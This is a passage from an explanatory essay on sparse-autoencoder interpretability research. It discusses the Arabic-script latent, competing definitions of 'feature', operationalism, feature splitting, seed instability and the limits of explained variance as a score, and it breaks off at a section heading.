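Even a correct localization would explain little here. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, grants that such an answer is informative about the form in which the network holds the information, but objects that it postpones the question of how the network works the information out. The latent might simply pick up tokens from the Arabic alphabet. Or it might depend on grammar as well, which would be much harder to explain. On ordinary Arabic text the two possibilities look the same, and it takes less ordinary text to separate them:

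| Text | Alphabet detector | Detector of the language |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic in Arabic script | active | active |
| Farsi, which uses the same script | active | inactive |
| Random strings of Arabic letters | active | inactive |
| Arabic spelled in Latin letters | inactive | active |

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined a real latent of this kind. They worked at the AI company Anthropic with a very small transformer, which had one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP, and trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the MLP's activations. One latent, which they numbered A/1/3450, seemed to respond to Arabic script. To check, they needed a measure of Arabic script that owed nothing to the SAE. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic letters in blocks of their own, so they could score any string $s$ by

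$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)} ,$$

which is high when the string is much likelier in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

Arabic-script tokens made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, about 620 times their share of the text. They made up 25% of the tokens on which it was barely active and 98% of those on which its value exceeded 5. Across 40 million tokens, the latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the score. The latent was also active on Farsi and Urdu, which is evidence against it being an Arabic-language detector.

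The latent isn't exactly an alphabet detector either. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another latent was active there instead. Some Arabic letters take up two tokens, and the latent is typically active only on the second, while a third latent is active on the first. So "the network's Arabic feature" is a loose name for one of several latents that divide up the script's tokens. Bricken and colleagues were careful to write "Arabic script", but people can easily drop "script" in conversation.

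Labels can also mislead if people write them from the strongest activations alone. A latent from Anthropic's later work on a much larger model has the nickname "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name fits only when the latent is very active, which was under a tenth of its activations on a rough reading of the published graph. A researcher who tries to explain "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" may therefore be wrong about the latent as well as the network.

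### What researchers mean by "feature"

The word "feature" makes this substitution easier. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. "The network has an Arabic feature" can mean that somebody has found a certain direction, or that the network represents the property of being Arabic. Evidence for the direction can then be mistaken for evidence that the network represents the property.

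When asked for a definition, many interpretability researchers say that features are the primitives of the network's computation, like the variables of a computer program. In practice they more often mean a salient property of the input that the network represents, and that they can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. Theoretical work often takes the features as given, for instance as the inputs to a toy model. *Toy Models of Superposition* tentatively proposed a more unusual definition, discussed by Smith, in which a feature is any input property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network.

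These definitions differ in whether they allow a latent to be mistaken:

| A feature is | Can a latent fail to capture one? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| a variable in the network's computation | yes | the computation does not use that variable |
| an input property that the network represents and researchers can manipulate | yes | the latent is active on the wrong inputs, or changing it has the wrong effects |
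| a property that would get its own neuron in a large enough network | in principle | a larger network without such a neuron, if it is large enough |
| whatever latent an SAE learns | no | nothing |
| any subspace of the activations | no | nothing, but what the subspace means is a separate question |

The definition in terms of computation is the most demanding, and researchers can seldom apply it because the networks whose variables they know with confidence are mostly small ones trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. The definition in terms of an input property is the most practical of those that allow a tool's output to be wrong. Under the definition in terms of larger networks, showing that an output is wrong is harder than it seems, because someone who expects a neuron and doesn't find it can always say that the network needs to be larger.

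Some researchers knowingly accept the last definition in the table. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls any subspace a feature and treats whether it means anything as an empirical question. This is safe because the claim about meaning is not part of the definition and can still be tested. Problems start when a writer switches definitions partway through. Bricken and colleagues first introduce features as a basic set of meaningful directions from which more complex ones can be made, and a latent could fail to match any of those. They then use the same word for the SAE's latents. They say they take no position on whether a network is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but a reader who sees "feature" several hundred times in the rest of the paper may forget that.

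### The weak and strong linear representation hypotheses

Many researchers also assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features as directions in its activations. This assumption makes it easier to take latents for features. Smith distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which it is true of some and perhaps many features, from a strong version, in which it is true of all or nearly all. Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak version well, but that finding many linear features does little to support the strong one.

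SAE research often also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this and the strong version were both true, a long enough list of directions and their meanings would describe everything the network computes. Substitution would then do little harm if the SAE had found the right directions, because an account of the latents would also be an account of the network.

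Smith gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might have a similar variable. Even if that variable had its own direction, a researcher who labelled latents by the texts that activate them would probably not make sense of it. Other knowledge may have no direction at all. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. When it picks a strong move because of its search, there may be no internal variable that represents the reason. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls such knowledge tacit, meaning that it is present in the behaviour of the whole system and may not correspond to any entry in a dictionary of directions.

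Representing features as directions is also a different matter from being able to read them off. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis into linear representation, meaning that the network embeds features linearly in its activations, and linear accessibility, meaning that a linear readout can recover them. A small case shows the difference. Suppose that a network stores three features in a plane, with directions $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ of length one at 120 degrees to each other. The directions sum to zero. A linear readout $w$ that isolates feature 1 has to ignore the other two, so $w \cdot \phi_2 = w \cdot \phi_3 = 0$, but then

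$$w \cdot \phi_1 = -\,w \cdot \phi_2 - w \cdot \phi_3 = 0 ,$$

and the readout ignores feature 1 as well. A non-linear readout can succeed if only one feature is active at a time. The dot product of the activation with $\phi_1$ is positive when feature 1 is active and negative when either of the others is, so an SAE encoder that sets negative values to zero would isolate feature 1. A purely linear probe would not. What a researcher finds in the network can thus depend on the kind of readout even where the linear picture of its representations is correct.

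Researchers cannot establish the strong version of the hypothesis by collecting latents, because an SAE returns directions whatever the network does. Smith suggested in 2024 that the stronger forms predict that a large enough or well enough tuned SAE should settle on one particular set of features, but knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Smith later judged that the argument had been correct and had anticipated a shift away from the strong version in work on SAEs. Smith may be right, but researchers can give up a hypothesis and keep the habits that went with it, such as calling every latent a feature.

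### Defining a concept by its measurement

A researcher might reply that a feature is simply what an SAE finds, and that scientists may define terms as they like. This is a form of operationalism, the view that a concept's meaning lies in the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman developed the view partly because his own experiments reached pressures at which every existing gauge failed. His main example in *The logic of modern physics* (Bridgman, 1927) was length. To know what length is, he argued, people need only a procedure for finding the length of any object, such as laying a rod end to end along it. In general, he wrote, a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

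Bridgman had a good reason for being so strict. Physicists before Einstein had assumed that two distant events either were simultaneous or were not, without asking how anyone would find out. Einstein showed that the answer depends on the observer's motion. Bridgman thought that physicists who defined concepts by operations would never suffer such a shock again, because a description of experience in terms of experience always fits. But a description that always fits is a problem for interpretability researchers, since it cannot be wrong about the network.

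Psychologists took up similar ideas. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring (1923) wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." Critics had complained that the tests put too much weight on speed and were unfair to people who worked slowly but accurately. Boring answered that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it. If their work is better in some other way, they have "a special ability which is not intelligence as the tests test it". Similarly, he took the low scores of some competent army surgeons to mean only that they had acquired their competence relatively late. With intelligence defined this way, it is hard to see how he could have accepted any slow but brilliant person as evidence against the tests.

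This complaint is an instance of the standard objection to operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits Donald Gillies with the point that if a method of measurement completely defines a concept, the method is valid by convention, and there is no sense in asking whether it is valid. The question becomes interesting only when the concept has some further meaning that the measurements can agree or disagree with. In the same way, if "feature" means "latent of this SAE", it makes no sense to ask whether the SAE found the network's features.

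Operationalists can reasonably reply that research has to start somewhere. Boring called his definition narrow and meant it to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He also regretted that they had not picked a more technical word, since "intelligence" ordinarily means so much more. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that later psychologists used operational definitions as provisional tools, to specify which observations they would treat as signs of something they did not yet understand. In the interview *‘Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart’* (Sutton, 2025), she gave the example of implicit memory, which researchers first identified through priming tests. These tests measure how earlier exposure to something, such as a word, affects later performance, even in people who do not remember the exposure. Psychologists could treat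 the results as a sign of implicit memory and then study how good a sign they were.

An SAE latent can serve as a provisional sign of a feature in the same way. Strict operationalism is in one respect the safer policy. Bridgman held that two sets of operations make two concepts and should strictly have two names. "Latent 3450 of run A/1" would fit that rule, because the name implies nothing about any other SAE or about Arabic. Substitution combines the narrow definition with the broad name, so that researchers measure latent 3450 but report on how the model recognises Arabic.

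Bridgman allowed scientists to keep one name for two procedures if the results agreed wherever both applied. Agreement between two SAEs, however, does not by itself prove that both have found a feature. Green notes in *Operationism again* that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly may both read 37. Agreement matters only if there is some account of what both procedures measure. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same text from a different random start, trained an SAE on that transformer, and found a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of A/1/3450. But both transformers had learned from the same text, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that latents could in theory reflect structure in the text that the network does not use. They therefore also tested the latent's effects on the network's output.

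### Three questions for telling substitution from revision

Researchers may change what they set out to explain, as the geneticists did who moved from eye colour to enzymes. Three questions help to tell a revision of that kind from a substitution:

1. Can researchers detect the phenomenon, under its new description, without the tool?
2. Could the tool have missed it?
3. Does the new description predict anything outside the tool's output?

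For the work on enzymes and on kinesin's gait, the answer to all three questions is yes. A no to the first question does not necessarily invalidate early research, since psychologists had little besides priming tests when they began to study implicit memory. If the answer to the second is no, the tool defines the phenomenon, because no possible state of the system would count as a miss. Tools can also report things that are not there, and detecting such errors requires control experiments. A no to the third question is the most serious, because the description then applies only to the tool.

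For latent A/1/3450, the answer to the first question depends on the description. Researchers can detect Arabic script using Unicode alone, and they can measure how well the network predicts Arabic-script tokens. To detect the Arabic language, they would need text labeled by language, because Farsi also uses Arabic script.

The tool could also have missed Arabic script, because SAE training uses no Unicode blocks or labels and might not have produced a latent that matched the script. The latent it did produce missed "al-". Bricken and colleagues point to a second latent that covers it, and they may well be right that several latents together respond to Arabic script. But someone who can choose from 4,096 latents, and add another after every miss, can make a group of them fit a great many things. A fair test would choose the group using one body of text and score it on another.

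A single success also doesn't show how often SAEs fail. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this latent and a few others because these were easy to analyse. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* asks instead for "called-shot" features, which researchers would name in advance and then look for. It concludes that the SAEs of the time failed this test.

The answer to the third question is the clearest yes. SAE training here used only the MLP's activations, so the network's predictions are an independent check. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero on Arabic-script text, the network became worse at predicting the Arabic-script tokens, and the effect was larger where the latent had been more active. The only tokens that the latent had made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. They also gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10, held the latent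 at its highest observed value, and found that the continuations fitted their interpretation. There would have been no reason to expect these results if the latent had merely reflected a pattern in the training text.

The claim that this network has a direction that is active on Arabic script and makes more of it likely is about the network, and it has survived tests it could have failed. The claim that the network recognises Arabic with its Arabic feature goes further, because it treats a script as a language and one contributor as the whole mechanism. Joshi and colleagues note that when researchers remove a component and the behaviour changes, this measures the effect of the removal on the prompts they tried, but does not yet show that the behaviour depends on that component alone. Answering Smith's question would also still require tracing the computation back from the latent, through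 the MLP's neurons, to the tokens, and explaining what makes the latent active on one token of a letter and not on the other.

Most latents have been tested far less than this one. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues them, lists a latent from an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, with the label "various forms of the Arabic script", written by another language model, GPT-4o mini. According to Joshi and colleagues, the evidence for such labels is usually that they predict when the latent will be active on new text, which is still a prediction about the latent. The answer to the third question is therefore no on that evidence alone. To change that answer, somebody would have to alter the latent's value while Llama is running and see what happens to the text it writes.

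## Feature splitting and the number of features

Bricken and colleagues found their Arabic-script latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They also trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on activations from the same transformer, and the latents differed between sizes. If latents are features, then the number of features in this transformer depends on the dictionary size.

### From one base64 latent to three

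The standard example is base64, a way of writing computer data as text with 64 characters, mostly letters and digits. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three latents for base64, which together covered roughly the same tokens, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

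One of the three latents was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both made much the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit latent raised the probability of digits far less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token encoding six spaces. When they decoded the top examples of all three latents, they found readable text only in those of the third, a distinction they had not been looking for.

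"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would form clusters with very similar directions, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with a few broader latents. On this view, a small dictionary roughly summarizes a large one, and finding the correct number of latents matters less than it might seem.

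The conjecture is hard to test because nobody can train an unlimited dictionary, and it is compatible with any number of latents in a finite one. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a dictionary with fewer latents than concepts should miss some concepts or have some share a latent, while one with more latents than concepts should have some latents that stay inactive or duplicate others. But a researcher would need a list of the concepts at some chosen level of detail to find the right size this way, and nobody has a complete list for a large language model.

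### Six latents or nine

A larger dictionary can also match the true features less closely. In an example from Smith, a network represents coloured shapes with six features: red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. The feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the activation for a blue square is $h = \phi_{\text{blue}} + \phi_{\text{square}}$. An SAE with six latents can have one for each feature, but an SAE with nine can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape, with the direction $(\phi_{\text{blue}} + \phi_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ for blue squares.

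| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Their values | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

The network has six features by construction. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but the one with nine latents has the lower loss because it has room for the combinations, and using them lowers the penalty.

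The two dictionaries tie on error only because colour and shape are always equally strong here. If a vivid red square produces $2\phi_{\text{red}} + \phi_{\text{square}}$, the smallest possible squared error depends on how many latents the researcher allows to be active:

| Active latents allowed | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

The nine latents fit this activation better if a researcher allows only one active latent, but a researcher who allows two will prefer the six. Green triangles would offer another test if the training text contained none. The six latents could still rebuild a green triangle, but the combination latents couldn't, because every one that includes green also adds a circle or a square.

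### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues looked at what happens in real dictionaries. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, all with the same sparsity penalty. Some of the results were:

| Dictionary size | Average active latents | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
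| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The gains get smaller, but they don't stop at any size that could pass for the number of features.

To find out what the larger dictionaries added, they developed a method called stitching. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they called it a novel latent. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the combined SAE now included it twice. They called this a reconstruction latent and swapped it in for its counterparts instead of adding it. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular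 ones. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

Adding novel latents and then swapping the others in groups turned the 768-latent SAE, step by step, into one with 12,288 latents. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smallest SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error was 2.52, compared with 2.23 elsewhere. The smallest SAE had evidently missed something that the larger one captured, so it was not just a coarser summary of the larger one.

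Some of the reconstruction latents were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, as in the base64 example. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To see whether such latents are compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a new SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

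Leask and colleagues then gave the language model GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. The researchers conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often compounds, and that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features.

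The evidence that small dictionaries miss information is stronger than the evidence that some directions are compounds of others. The stitching experiments measure error against GPT-2's own activations, whereas a meta-SAE, being another SAE, returns a sum of a few directions whether or not the network itself combines Germany and electricity to represent Einstein. This meta-SAE also reproduced only 55% of the variance in the directions it decomposed, and the missing part may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

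### Latents with arbitrary exceptions

The pressure towards compounds can also damage a latent that looks sensible. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a latent for words starting with L alongside a latent for the token "lion". If the network represents both properties, the activation for "lion" contains $\phi_{\text{L}} + \phi_{\text{lion}}$. Two active latents could reconstruct this sum, but a lion latent pointing along it can reconstruct it alone. The L latent then fails to activate on "lion", though it still activates on "lamp" and "letter".

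David Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption. It is easy to miss because researchers label a latent from passages where it is active, and it is inactive in the exceptions. A researcher who labels this latent "starts with L" will conclude that the network failed to register the first letter of "lion", when the failure was only in the SAE.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to what they call incoherent splitting, where two latents divide one concept along an arbitrary boundary. They built a visual tool for finding such cases, and three interpretability researchers used it on an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. One researcher found a latent active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another active only on "state". Both latents had accurate descriptions, and the researcher noticed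 the problem only after reading their examples side by side and seeing that the "sta" latent seemed to cover every such word except "state".

The three experts' sessions yielded 57, 18 and 42 latents in this category. These counts suggest that incoherent splitting is rare, though they are probably underestimates. Each expert inspected a few dozen pairs by hand, and a classifier extended the judgments to the rest. One of the researchers later labelled a reference set with more time and the help of a language model, and the sessions had identified between 23% and 44% of the incoherent splits in it.

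### Different seeds, different latents

Researchers at least choose dictionary size and sparsity deliberately. Paulo and Belrose held both fixed and changed only the random seed, training their SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, and called a latent shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

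In Pythia 160M, a small open language model, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared only 30%. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many unshared latents had poor descriptions, but some had good ones. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and seemed to be about characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who trained only one of these SAEs would have had no reason to suspect that the country-name latent depended on the seed.

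Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local minima, so training can settle on different solutions. They recommend thinking of an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations. Their results are also a problem for the conjecture about true features. If larger dictionaries came closer to one idealized set, larger SAEs trained with different seeds should agree more than smaller ones do, but in Pythia they agreed less.

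### The shapes an SAE can find

The encoder's formula limits what a single latent can detect. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these limits by identifying which activations make a given latent active. In the simplest SAE, a latent is active on an activation $h$ when $w \cdot h + b$ is positive, where $w$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and $b$ is its bias. The activations that make it active therefore all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

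| SAE type | Activations that make one latent active | What this presupposes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (sets negative values to zero) | everything on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU (also learns a threshold for each latent) | the same | the same |
| TopK (keeps the $k$ largest values) | a set of pyramid-shaped regions | concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions |

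Some networks distinguish concepts by magnitude, which breaks the ReLU assumption. Suppose a network marks the first, second and third items of a list with the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU latent that is active on 2 and not on 1 will also be active on 3, so it can represent "second or later" but not "second" alone. TopK's weakness is that it uses $k$ latents for every activation, even if some concepts occupy one dimension and others several. Hindupur and colleagues infer that different kinds of SAE will recover different concepts from the same network, a limitation SAEs share with BACON. They designed a new kind of SAE for concepts that the usual ones miss.

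Days of the week are a likely case of a concept that needs more than one dimension, because they form a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study such cases. A manifold, in their loose use of the word, is a curved structure of few dimensions on which the activations for a concept lie, such as a circle for weekdays. An SAE can cover a circle with many latents, each active on a short arc. If the circle has radius one, $n$ latents are evenly spaced around it and only the nearest is active, the largest reconstruction error is $\sin(180°/n)$:

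| Latents around the circle | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.10 |

Each doubling of the number of latents roughly halves the error, and this can go on forever. No number of latents is right, because the network has a single circle. The example of the coloured shapes did have a right answer, six, even though the penalty favoured a different one.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active together along the whole curve. In shattering, each latent is active on its own stretch. In dilution, many latents are active on overlapping stretches and no small group accounts for the curve. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. For calendar years, in most of the SAEs, some latents followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others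 followed the decade.

Their evidence for the curves is of mixed quality. They show the curves in plots made with principal component analysis, which would produce an arch even for the four villages in a row. They also move the network's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the output changes smoothly. This shows that the position affects the output. But a network's output probabilities vary continuously along almost any path, so a better test would compare a path along the curve with a shortcut across the middle.

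### What a split can mean

When one latent gives way to several in a larger dictionary, at least three explanations are possible. The network may really distinguish the cases, the sparsity penalty may have produced compounds, or the SAE may be cutting up a curve. A researcher who looks only at the latents and their labels will find all three plausible, since every piece is likely to have a sensible description. They do make different predictions:

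| Explanation | If more latents may be active | If the dictionary grows | In the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer structure in the network | the narrow latents remain | splitting stops when the distinctions run out | the cases have different effects on the output |
| Product of the sparsity penalty | the broad latent returns | more combinations get latents of their own | one shared variable affects all the cases |
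| A curve cut into pieces | more pieces overlap | the pieces keep getting smaller | the effect changes gradually along the curve |

For the base64 digits, researchers would first compare the network's predictions after a single digit with its predictions after a letter, without using an SAE. If the network assigns digits a lower probability after a digit than after a letter, it distinguishes the two cases. Researchers would then have to change the latents' values to find out whether it uses those two directions to do so.

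Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ran a test that bears on the sparsity penalty. They studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. One of their test cases was spelling, which anybody can check without an SAE. In each dictionary they looked for a latent that was active on everything starting with "a", and measured how much of each two-letter group it covered. For one of the models they got:

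| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents and the broad latent had nearly vanished, a textbook feature split. At the largest size, the broad latent returned alongside the narrow ones. The smaller SAEs in this series had 32 active latents and the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the broad latent no longer dipped at the middle size. Tight sparsity was therefore the main reason it had nearly vanished. The distinction between "ab" and "ap" is still real, so a single split can partly reflect finer structure and partly result from the sparsity constraint.

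For curves, Bhalla and colleagues propose looking at which latents are active together. They fit a statistical model that estimates how strongly the activity of each pair of latents is linked, after accounting for the other latents. Latents that jointly span a curve should have positive links, latents that divide it between them should have negative links, and dilution should give a mixture. In a test on colours, weekdays and temperature, grouping latents by these links put the right ones together, but grouping them by the similarity of their directions did not. This matters for stitching, which uses directions to decide which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues' method still starts from latents, so it can suggest that a curve exists, but experiments on the network have to confirm it.

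### What defenders of SAEs can reply

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task. This is reasonable, much as biologists choose a microscope's magnification to suit what they are studying, but researchers who do this can no longer claim that the network has a particular number of features. They also need to score their choice on text they did not use to make it, as they do when choosing a group of latents for Arabic script.

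Another approach is to build several levels of detail into one dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each must reconstruct the activation by itself, so narrow latents cannot simply replace broad ones. HierarchicalTopK SAEs do something similar with the number of active latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared HierarchicalTopK with ordinary TopK on GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK reduced the share of latents that almost never reappeared with another seed from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell only from 0.892 to 0.876. Nesting does not solve the problem of curves, though. Bhalla and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs among their five types, and on average across the types, no small group of latents captured a curve.

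In the most ambitious defence, Peng and colleagues argue that atomic features exist and that large SAEs with the right sparsity will find them. They prove that if every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from some list, and any $K$ of those directions can occur together at strengths that vary freely, then no other dictionary can rebuild all the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ active latents. The coloured shapes fail the second condition because nothing is both red and blue, which is why nine latents could do better than six there. Weekdays presumably fail it too.

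They also prove that a dictionary too small for all the features should recover the most common ones first, if its sparsity is right. The guarantee is weak because it covers a smaller share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows, but testable predictions follow from it. Latents in a small SAE should persist in every larger one, and about 70% of those in the 4,096-latent SAEs did. SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and they shared between 26% and 59%, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Smith had asked in 2024 for evidence that SAEs settle on one set of features, and these results provide some evidence of this, at least for embedding models.

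It does not yet show that the latents of the largest SAE are the atoms. When Peng and colleagues break smaller-SAE latents into components, they use the latents of the 131,072-latent SAE as stand-ins for atomic features, so their analysis assumes that those latents are atomic, which a sceptic would dispute. The spelling test doesn't have this weakness. As a remedy, they recommend allowing more active latents, but Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found that SAEs with different seeds then agree less. In GPT-2, the share of latents that almost never reappeared rose from 5.3% to 11.8% when the number of active latents was raised from 32 to 80.

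Gerasimov and colleagues respond to instability by looking for what SAEs trained from different seeds share besides individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a counterpart in at most 5%. Silencing stable latents did much more harm to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token, than silencing four times as many unstable ones. The effect on next-token prediction is better evidence that stable latents reflect something GPT-2 uses, because that measure is independent of the SAE's training objective.

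Two SAEs can also disagree about every latent while describing the same region of activation space. Suppose that one has latents along the three axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and that another has

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right) .$$

These directions are also perpendicular to one another and span the same space. The highest cosine similarity between a latent of one SAE and a latent of the other is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 no latents count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar among the unstable latents of GPT-2. Individually these latents did not recur, but the main directions of the subspace they spanned in one run also approximated the unstable latents of other runs well. The same thing happened in synthetic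 data whose true features they knew. They add that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

By their measure, the shared subspace's effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the number available, and any two subspaces of that size overlap a good deal by chance. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The most stable SAEs in their comparison were the older kind with a sparsity penalty, where 81% of latents were stable, but explained variance was only 0.83, against 0.89 for TopK at about the same sparsity. A researcher who studies subspaces instead of latents can no longer say how many features the network has, because infinitely many sets of axes describe the same subspace equally well.

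## Reconstruction error and replacement models

Dictionaries of different sizes divide the recovered part of an activation differently, but each leaves a part unrecovered. This part is the reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat h$. An account of the network in terms of latents omits it, so researchers need some idea of what it contains. The error is also one of the few places where evidence from the network could count against the tool.

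### A high score with the important part missing

Researchers usually summarize the error as explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

The averages run over activations from a large body of text, and $\bar h$ is the mean activation. A tool that always returned $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

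Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers. One is 10 in English text and −10 in French. The other is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and later layers use it to choose the verb form. If all four combinations are equally common, the mean activation is zero and the average squared length is 101. Two very bad tools then get very different scores:

| The tool recovers | Squared error | Explained variance | Verb forms |
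|---|---|---|---|
| only the language | 1 | 99% | no better than chance |
| only the subject's number | 100 | 1% | all correct |

The score depends on how much each number varies, which may be unrelated to how much later layers rely on it. The score also rises if the language number grows. With values of ±20, the tool that recovers only the language would score 99.75% and still lose every verb.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), one researcher's log of experiments, describes something similar in real networks. In the middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, activations vary more as networks get larger. This inflates explained variance, even though the reconstructions preserve the network's behaviour less well. The log covers a narrow range of cases, but the arithmetic applies to any tool with this score. (An SAE can also score well while recovering few of the known features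 in a synthetic test.)

### Running the network on reconstructions

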